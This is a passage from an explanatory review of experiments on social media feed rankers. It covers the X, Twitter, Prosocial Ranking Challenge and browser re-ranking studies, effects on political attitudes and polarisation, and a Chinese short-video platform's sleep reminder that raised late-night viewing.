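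This produced two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Among those who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. Gauthier and colleagues compared only people who had started on the same feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking statistical significance at the 5% level.

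| Outcome | Switching the ranker on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined (higher = more conservative) | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
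| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Among users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

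The effects of switching the algorithm on and off are not symmetrical, at least between these two groups of people. One significant result and one non-significant result would not prove this, because the second test could have been too weak, but here it was strong enough. Judging from the published figures, switching off plausibly changed the combined index by between about −0.03 and +0.06 SD. Undoing the effect of switching on would require a change of −0.12 SD, far outside that range.

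The X results are consistent with those from Facebook and Instagram. In both studies, switching the ranker off did not change political attitudes, and no condition changed affective polarisation. The X study also found that switching the ranker on, which the Meta experiment did not test, changed opinions about current events. Such opinions are probably easier to shift than party loyalty.

### How the effect could outlast the ranker

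Gauthier and colleagues propose a three-step explanation, starting with what the ranker added to people's feeds. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their feeds, whichever one they were using. A language model then sorted the posts by type and political leaning, and human readers checked a sample of the results.

| Posts shown | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
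|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest political change is that activists replace news organisations. After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that posts from news outlets fell by 58% and posts from activists rose by 27%. Activists on both sides gained, but conservative ones gained proportionally more. Posts from conservative news outlets fell along with those from liberal ones, so the ranker was not simply favouring everything on the right.

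People who switched the ranker on acted on what they saw. They became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), but not liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the ranker off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

Finally, the new follows changed the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks, the researchers checked what people who had switched the ranker on would see if they switched back. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment. A user who turns the ranker off therefore still sees posts from accounts that the ranker helped to choose.

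A little algebra shows why "switching off does nothing" doesn't imply that "switching on did nothing". Suppose that a person's attitude is

y = aF + bN

where F is 1 while the ranker is on and 0 while it is off, and N is the number of accounts the person follows because the ranker once showed them. Switching on raises F from 0 to 1 and gradually raises N from 0 to some number n, so attitudes change by a + bn. Switching off takes F back to 0 but leaves N at n, so attitudes change only by −a. If a is close to zero, the person who switches off does not change at all, however large bn is. The estimates from X fit this pattern, with a near 0 and bn near 0.12. N could also stand for anything else that outlasts the ranker, such as an opinion that the person has simply got used to holding.

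The same reasoning may apply to Facebook. Messing, a researcher at New York University, argued in a letter to *Science* that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people form on the platform. A chronological feed would draw on those same networks. A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) also suggests that removing ranking may have a limited effect. Without it, the simulated users engaged less on average and spread their attention more evenly, but only among accounts they already followed.

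New follows can hardly explain the whole shift in attitudes, though. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the ranker on followed any conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who did not. If only that additional 3.7% had changed their minds, each would have had to move by more than 3 SD to produce the average shift of 0.12 SD. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. But it is more likely that seven weeks of promoted posts changed some opinions directly, and that new follows then helped to sustain the change.

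The raw figures also hint that the effect lasts. Among people who stayed on the ranked feed throughout, 41.0% held negative views of Zelensky. Those who switched the ranker on started out close to the chronological group's 33.4% and ended at almost exactly 41.0%. Among people who left the ranked feed for seven weeks, the share was still 40.2%.

### How far the result on X can stretch

Random assignment makes the results trustworthy within each half of the experiment, but not comparable between the halves, because the researchers did not choose which feed people started on. The 24% who started on the chronological feed had deliberately switched from the default. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for serious news. Perhaps people who care enough to change that setting also react more strongly to political posts.

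Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other on age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Many people in the chronological group had presumably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default. If its effects last, these users should already have had some of them when the experiment began, so the experiment may understate what the ranked feed does to someone who has never seen it.

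The most direct test of persistence would be to switch the ranker on for people who had not been using it, and then off again. No group in this experiment went through both changes. The claim that the effect outlasts the ranker is a good inference from combining the results of two groups with different histories.

Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, though they had a small financial reason to say so. The researchers could check this for participants with the browser extension, and found 89% on the right feed. People who ignore their assignment usually make an effect look smaller than it is. About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey. The rate was slightly higher among those who had to change feeds (22.7% against 20.9%), but the results held up under a standard check for this problem.

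The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is also imprecise. It is based on data from about 1,200 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be trivial or almost twice the estimate.

The X experiment also covers only one platform at one time. Half of the posts in X's ranked feed were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook in 2020, so X had far more opportunity to influence opinions. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has changed its ranking algorithm many times since. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) describes a newer study in which the political pattern looks different.

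Like the Meta study, this one could not capture the ranker's influence on what other people post.

### Twitter's own holdout

Since 2016, Twitter had kept a randomly chosen holdout group of accounts on a chronological feed, and by 2020 nearly two million of them were still active each day. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, a team that included Twitter staff, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

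They measured amplification, which they defined for any set of tweets as

amplification = (share of ranked group who saw them ÷ share of holdout who saw them − 1) × 100%

A value of 0% means both groups were equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means ranking doubled their reach. A user counted as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

The team examined tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases threefold. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany, the difference between the parties was not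 significant.

When the team looked at politicians one by one, however, party made no detectable difference to how much each was amplified. Both findings can be true because a party's total reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose that ranking brings 1,000 new readers to each of two politicians in the same party. The party reaches 2,000 more people if the two groups are entirely different, but only 1,000 more if they are the same. A party can therefore gain more than its rival even when its individual members do not.

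Where far-left or far-right parties had many seats, ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties. For American news, the result depended on whose ratings were used to classify the outlets. With one set of ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets gained slightly more than left-leaning ones. With another, outlets on the partisan left gained the least, and the other categories gained mostly similar amounts.

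Twitter's ranking already gave the mainstream right an advantage in most of these countries well before Musk bought the company, so he may not have caused the tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023. Huszár and colleagues did not establish what caused the earlier advantage. They suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, in which case a formula with no political content could still favour one side.

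The holdout group saw what people with ranked feeds chose to share, and this interference probably made the two groups look more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranker, so the ranker kept changing during the experiment, partly in response to the experiment's results.

Even so, the holdout's members had never had a ranked Twitter feed, so they had no follows left over from one. Neither of the later experiments had such a group. In 2020, Twitter could have surveyed both groups to compare people after four years with the ranker and four years without it, although it would have had to allow for people who had left, since chronological feeds lose more users. Huszár and colleagues measured what the two groups saw but did not survey their opinions.

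## Rankers built by outsiders: what happens when engagement is not the goal

The main experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. But few people think chronological order is the best way to arrange posts, and a platform that stopped ranking by engagement could rank by something else. Some researchers have asked users which posts they want to see. Others have written their own rankers and used them to reorder a platform's posts before users see them.

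### Asking users about each tweet

In February 2023, a team led by the computer scientist Smitha Milli collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and rated the emotions each author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side. The table gives some results, in standard deviations, from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

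| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

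An earlier version of the paper reported some of these results as percentages. Of the political tweets the ranker chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%.

Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own tests showed that people spend more time on the site when the feed is ranked, so time spent and stated preference seem to differ mostly over politics.

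The participants were reacting to single tweets right after reading them, and the effect on their feelings may have faded within the hour. The null results from Facebook and Instagram give some reason to think so. The sample was also younger than Twitter's users overall and more Democratic (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). However, the experiment on X found that a user's chronological feed partly reflects accounts the ranker once recommended, so the comparison may understate the long-run effect of ranking.

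### How behaviour can misreport what people want

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model how a platform could sincerely try to please its users and still fail. They borrow psychology's distinction between System 1, which is quick and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. The model treats a user's System 2 preferences as their true preferences. But the platform sees only behaviour and can't tell which system produced it.

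A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose that the first n items in a session are each worth v to the user on reflection, and that each item takes up time that would otherwise have been worth W. After n items nothing else in the feed is worth seeing and System 2 would stop, but System 1 goes on to one more item with probability p, then to another with probability p, and so on. On average this adds p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) items. The length of the session, L, and its net benefit to the user, U, are then

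L = n + p/(1 − p)

U = n(v − W) − Wp/(1 − p)

The next table takes v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | n | p | Items viewed (L) | Benefit to user (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 35 |
| Extremely tempting | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from 11 items to 19. An A/B test that counted items would show no difference between them, although one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other nearly halves it. With the fourth feed, the user would be better off not opening the app. If System 2 decides whether to open it, the user quits abruptly, even though each earlier change to the feed had raised engagement. A company that tracks retention will eventually notice people leaving, but only after a long run of encouraging test results.

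The model assumes that when reflection and impulse conflict, reflection is right. Economists have often preferred to trust behaviour, because survey answers may predict poorly what people do and may reflect what respondents think they ought to want, such as fewer arguments in their feeds. Still, the Twitter results are what we would expect from the model if political posts are more tempting than most.

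### When a reply means disagreement

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) looks more closely at which behaviour is misleading. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post, so the team could see which posts from followed accounts X's ranker was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed.

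To measure alignment, they compared a user's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which those values appeared in, or gained from, something else. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranker promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
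| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and they like and repost in keeping with those values. Replies don't follow this pattern, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the team recorded, but X's published 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the August 2026 code gave it ten times the weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and the ranker then predicts more replies to such posts and shows Democrats more of them.

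The loop is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is also thin, because it comes from 961 recorded actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65. The finding on promotion is firmer, since a second, preregistered study found a similar gap between the parties, although the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

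In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein said the reason for the gap was unclear. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be readier to engage with posts they disagree with. The ranker may also have changed since. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying the company has cut its recommendations of anger-provoking content by an order of magnitude.

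Other evidence links hostility to engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing far better than emotional language did. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress still get far more engagement for partisan attacks than for posts about their legislative achievements.

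These are correlations, and the people who follow combative politicians may enjoy conflict. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in an experiment. Those users engaged less, which is better evidence that toxicity itself holds people's attention.

### Re-ranking a feed from the browser

Researchers can hide posts without the company's permission because a web browser runs on the user's own computer. When someone opens X on a desktop, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension can intercept the reply before any posts appear on the screen and send them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores them. The server sends back a new order, and the page displays the posts in that order, in what looks to the user like an ordinary feed.

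Re-scoring posts slows the feed, which could annoy people, so researchers impose the same delay on the control group. An extension receives only a few dozen posts, already selected by the company's ranker, and anything else has to come from another source. It also has no effect on phone apps. The platform presumably keeps learning from how the user responds to the altered feed, which could reinforce or counteract the researchers' changes.

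Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X in the summer of 2024 to target political posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic norms. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment, or about 17 a day.

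The 1,256 participants were split between two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days with a normal feed, the treatment group in one experiment had hostile posts pushed far down the feed for a week. In the other, the treatment group had hostile posts from other participants' feeds added to their own. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

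| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. People felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but the emotions they reported after the experiment did not differ significantly. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

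Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation in a week, while three months of chronological order on Facebook had not detectably changed it. The most likely reason is that they made a narrower change to the feed, whereas chronological order changed it in several ways that may have offset one another. The participants on X also already had plenty of politics in their feeds, since the team had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

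The estimates are rough, however, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. If each hostile post had the same effect, removing 91% of them should have mattered about four times as much as adding 23%, yet the two effects were nearly the same size. Perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect, or the inserted ones were unusually hostile. With intervals this wide, the similarity could also be chance.

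The 2024 paper reports no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general attracted more than other posts. These results are in tension with the experiment on toxic content. However, the two teams removed different things (an insult in a football thread is toxic but not partisan), and the 2024 paper's experiment, which ran for a week with about 1,250 people, may have been too short and too small to detect a modest drop in time spent.

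### Five rankers on three platforms

A much larger team then tried the same technique for longer. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition, with help from a panel of academic judges. The organisers added two simpler ones built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded them.

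Several of the designs rely on "bridging", which means favouring material that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. The first two rankers in the table only reorder posts and comments, while the other three bring in posts that the platform had not chosen. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
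| Uprank Bridging | Moved up items showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and the like | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Lower, not significant |
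| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* |

The team analysed 9,386 people, with roughly 1,400 on each ranker and about twice as many in the control group. Their preregistered main analysis pooled the five rankers and found that affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point thermometer. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States for four decades, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but the trend is slow, and a change of 1.5 degrees is hard to notice in any one person.

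The Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggests that the result may be replicable. The two figures measure different things, however. Piccardi and colleagues reported only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees combines people becoming warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Whether feeling cooler towards one's own party counts as an improvement is a matter of opinion.

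General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. The lack of a gain in knowledge is odd, because the ranker adds news. But removing reshared posts on Facebook in 2020 reduced knowledge without changing polarisation, so what people know and whom they dislike may not be closely connected.

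### How far to trust 0.027

By the calculation in the first section, a simple comparison of averages would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Stray and colleagues gained precision by comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones and by pooling the rankers. The pooled result still only just clears the usual threshold for significance, and studies that only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it. Stray and colleagues also registered ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would have been a 40% chance of at least one looking significant.

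Three facts still support the result. All five estimates point the same way, the team chose its main analysis in advance, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction. But the experiment can't show which ranker is best. The difference between −0.042 and an insignificant result may be noise, and the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart.

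Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the team had hoped for up to 12,000. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, which reduces the risk of bias in the comparison, but those who kept the extension for months may not resemble those who removed it after two days. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

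The extension worked only on desktop computers. The team recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but many presumably still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably made the effects look smaller. The rankers started at different times between early September and early October, so by the last survey in January people had used them for three to four months. Based on industry experience, Stray and colleagues think that is about long enough for users to adjust to a new ranker.

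### Time spent and how people felt about it

The experiment had small effects on time spent, and these differed by platform. People with one of the new rankers spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. The organisers say they don't know why X was different.

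Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms are not always on the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which nothing can get better for society without getting worse for business. The result for X supports this, at least for time on desktop computers. If outsiders working from a few dozen preselected posts can increase the time people spend on X, its own ranker was not getting as much of their time as it could have. But a company cares more about whether people are still using the service next year, and a few months of data on active minutes are not enough to tell. The title of the organisers' summary also fits X better than Facebook or Reddit, where engagement did fall.

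Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index of survey questions. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). News is often depressing, and posts that contradict a person's assumptions can be unpleasant to read. Both rankers also added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The organisers add that they had no chance to refine the rankers with test users, as a company would.

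Add News had one of the two largest effects on polarisation and the worst effect on how people felt about their feeds. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had a similar effect on polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience. It would be the obvious choice for a platform that wanted to try just one of the five rankers, although the evidence for preferring it to the others is weak.

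### Giving people what they ask for

A platform could rank by what users say they want instead of deciding what is good for society. Milli's team simulated this with the tweets they had collected in 2023. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's.

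Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own party but about as much as before towards the opposing one, which suggests that users objected mainly to attacks on their own side. Its tweets did not differ significantly from those in Twitter's feed in how they made readers feel about either party.

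The simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker. Perhaps people would welcome polite posts from the other side if there were any to choose from. The team also found that choosing the less hostile tweets when scores were tied greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference made feeds less dominated by the user's own group, but it defined groups by race or religion, and people may prefer their own political side deliberately.

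Ranking by a person's values raises the same difficulty. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers let people set how much weight a feed gave to each of the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that matched their values and differed greatly from feeds ranked by engagement. But Epstein warns, in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), that such a tool could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. A feed that scored a perfect 1 on Epstein's alignment measure might be pleasant to read but leave its user unaware of what much of the country thinks.

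A cruder alternative is to mix random posts into the feed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses data from a large experiment to simulate this for users who tend to share toxic posts. When up to 60% of the feed was random, the effect on toxic sharing came from changes in how those users behaved. When at least 80% was random, toxic sharing fell a lot, but mainly because the users engaged less with the platform. They might share toxic posts on other platforms instead, just as people who lost Instagram's ranked feed in 2020 spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

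Bridging rankers deal with the echo problem directly, but someone has to decide that people should see more of what both sides approve of. Stray and colleagues accept that trying to change attitudes this way raises ethical and political questions. They say they aim to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Some political anger is justified, and a classifier that moves moral outrage down the feed will move some of that anger down too.

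### What adoption by a platform would change

Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. The ranker would reach people's phones, and users who became less hostile would share less hostile material with their friends. Most important, politicians and publishers would have a reason to write for a different formula. Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that they would notice the change.

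The last of these effects could also work in the opposite direction. No one who posted on X in 2024 had any reason to learn how to score well on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's classifiers, because they affected almost nobody's feed. If a whole platform used them, campaign staff would soon find out which words the classifiers score as compassionate. The classifiers had flaws even without anyone trying to exploit them. The team dropped one meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments.

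Testing that would require a network that actually uses such a ranker. Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, a social network that lets people use feeds made by outsiders. Other researchers have run an eight-week experiment on Bluesky with about 2,000 users, comparing an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one designed to show a representative range of posts. Outsiders can control both the new feed and the comparison feed on Bluesky, so a company can't alter the comparison feed halfway through, as Facebook did in 2020. However, people who choose a bridging feed are probably not the ones who most need it.

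## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Researchers who re-rank a feed from a browser can't see what the platform's own ranker learns from the altered feed. An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms gives a partial view. In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed, and late-night viewing went up. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) argues that the ranker learned from people's responses to the campaign, and that this kept viewing higher for weeks afterwards.

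### One boosted video per person

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical feed shows about 400 videos a day, and the user watches around 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. From 29 April to 6 May, when someone in the treatment group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a fixed bonus, b, to the score of every reminder:

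score = f(user, video, context) + b

The platform kept the size of b secret. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it. Once a reminder had appeared, the bonus stopped for that user, so nobody received more than one boosted reminder.

Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, split evenly between the two groups, and followed them through the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group, so the boost reached about one person in six.

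### Eight more weeks of late nights

During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These averages include people the boost never reached. Live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to, stayed the same, as did total use among people who never opened the app at night.

The next table comes from a separate analysis by week, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

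| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 weeks after | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 weeks after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% | not significant |

The late-night increase is clearly not due to chance, even in the eighth week. The lasting increase in total use is less certain, since it is statistically significant at the 5% level in only three of the eight weeks. If late-night use in the control group was about the same every week, roughly three-quarters of the additional late-night viewing happened after the campaign had ended, and an evaluation that stopped on 6 May would have missed that part.

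Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder because of the boost raised a person's late-night use by 93%. This figure is probably too high, because they divide the increase by an average that includes the third of users who never opened the app at night. Relative to the average for users who did, the increase is about 60%, and it would be smaller still if the people who saw a reminder used the app at night more than most.

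Even so, 60% is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip among about 3,200 videos in a person's feed over eight days. By comparison, replacing Facebook's entire ranked feed in 2020 changed time on the site by about a fifth. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment before relying on the exact figure.

The study measured viewing, not sleep, and some people may have switched from another app. The campaign may have reduced late-night use for a few people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before, late-night use fell by about 2%, though that could easily be chance.

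### Forced exploration

The explanation proposed by Luo and colleagues starts with what they think was an existing problem: the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. A ranker learns from responses to the videos it shows. If it underestimates how much someone likes a certain kind of video, it shows few of them and so collects little data to correct the estimate.

The boost then put a celebrity video into feeds where it would not otherwise have appeared. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. Some people responded well to the video, and their responses became training data, so at the next update the ranker raised its estimate of their interest in such videos. When the boost ended, their feeds suited them better, so they kept watching more.

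A simplified version of the paper's model shows why a temporary push could have a lasting effect. Let θ be the share of celebrity videos that would suit a user best, and m₀ the ranker's current estimate of it. After new data arrive, the estimate becomes

m₁ = m₀ + ω(θ − m₀)

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The model also assumes that updating is costly, so the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

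Suppose the ranker's estimate is 2%, the best share is 10%, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. In an ordinary week, with ω = 0.1, the estimate rises only to 2.8% and the feed doesn't change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 6% and the feed changes. The estimate then stays at 6% without any boost.

One clip seems unlikely to make the data so much more informative, because the average user already received about eight celebrity videos a day, and even the 20% of users who received the fewest got about three. The explanation is more plausible if the ranker learned something narrower from the reminders, such as that a user likes a particular actor.

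### What changed in the feed, and for whom

Luo and colleagues compared the two groups' feeds across 38 categories. The changes in this table are relative, so games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%.

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Change during campaign | Change in weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime and related | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
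| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Civic news | 4.85% | −1.1% | −0.9% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Celebrity videos gained much less than games. In a feed of 400 videos a day, the increase after the campaign comes to one more celebrity video every three weeks, or one every three or four days if only the people the boost had reached saw the increase.

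Luo and colleagues found that categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain more. The ranker may therefore have treated interest in a celebrity as a sign of broader tastes. The fall in music does not fit this explanation well, since many of the 28 celebrities were singers.

The researchers also divided people into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. During the campaign, the celebrity share of the feed did not rise in the highest group, but it rose by 1.1% in the second-highest, 1.7% in the third-highest and 0.6% in the two lowest. The researchers suggest that the ranker had the most to learn about people in the middle because it had some, but not enough, evidence of their interest.

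This adds little support, because the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The theory could also have explained the opposite pattern, since the people who had received the fewest celebrity videos might have been the most under-supplied.

### How far the data exclude other explanations

Novelty can't explain the whole result, because interest in a new kind of clip should fade within days and late-night use was still higher two months later. But the effect halved as soon as the campaign ended, so novelty may account for part of the initial rise.

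The clips might also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the ranker offered from how often people played it:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

Recommendations rose most in categories related to celebrities, but the share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked mainly by advertising celebrities, that share should have risen most for celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues accept that the clips could have made people like the platform as a whole more, although the flat live-stream figures are evidence against this.

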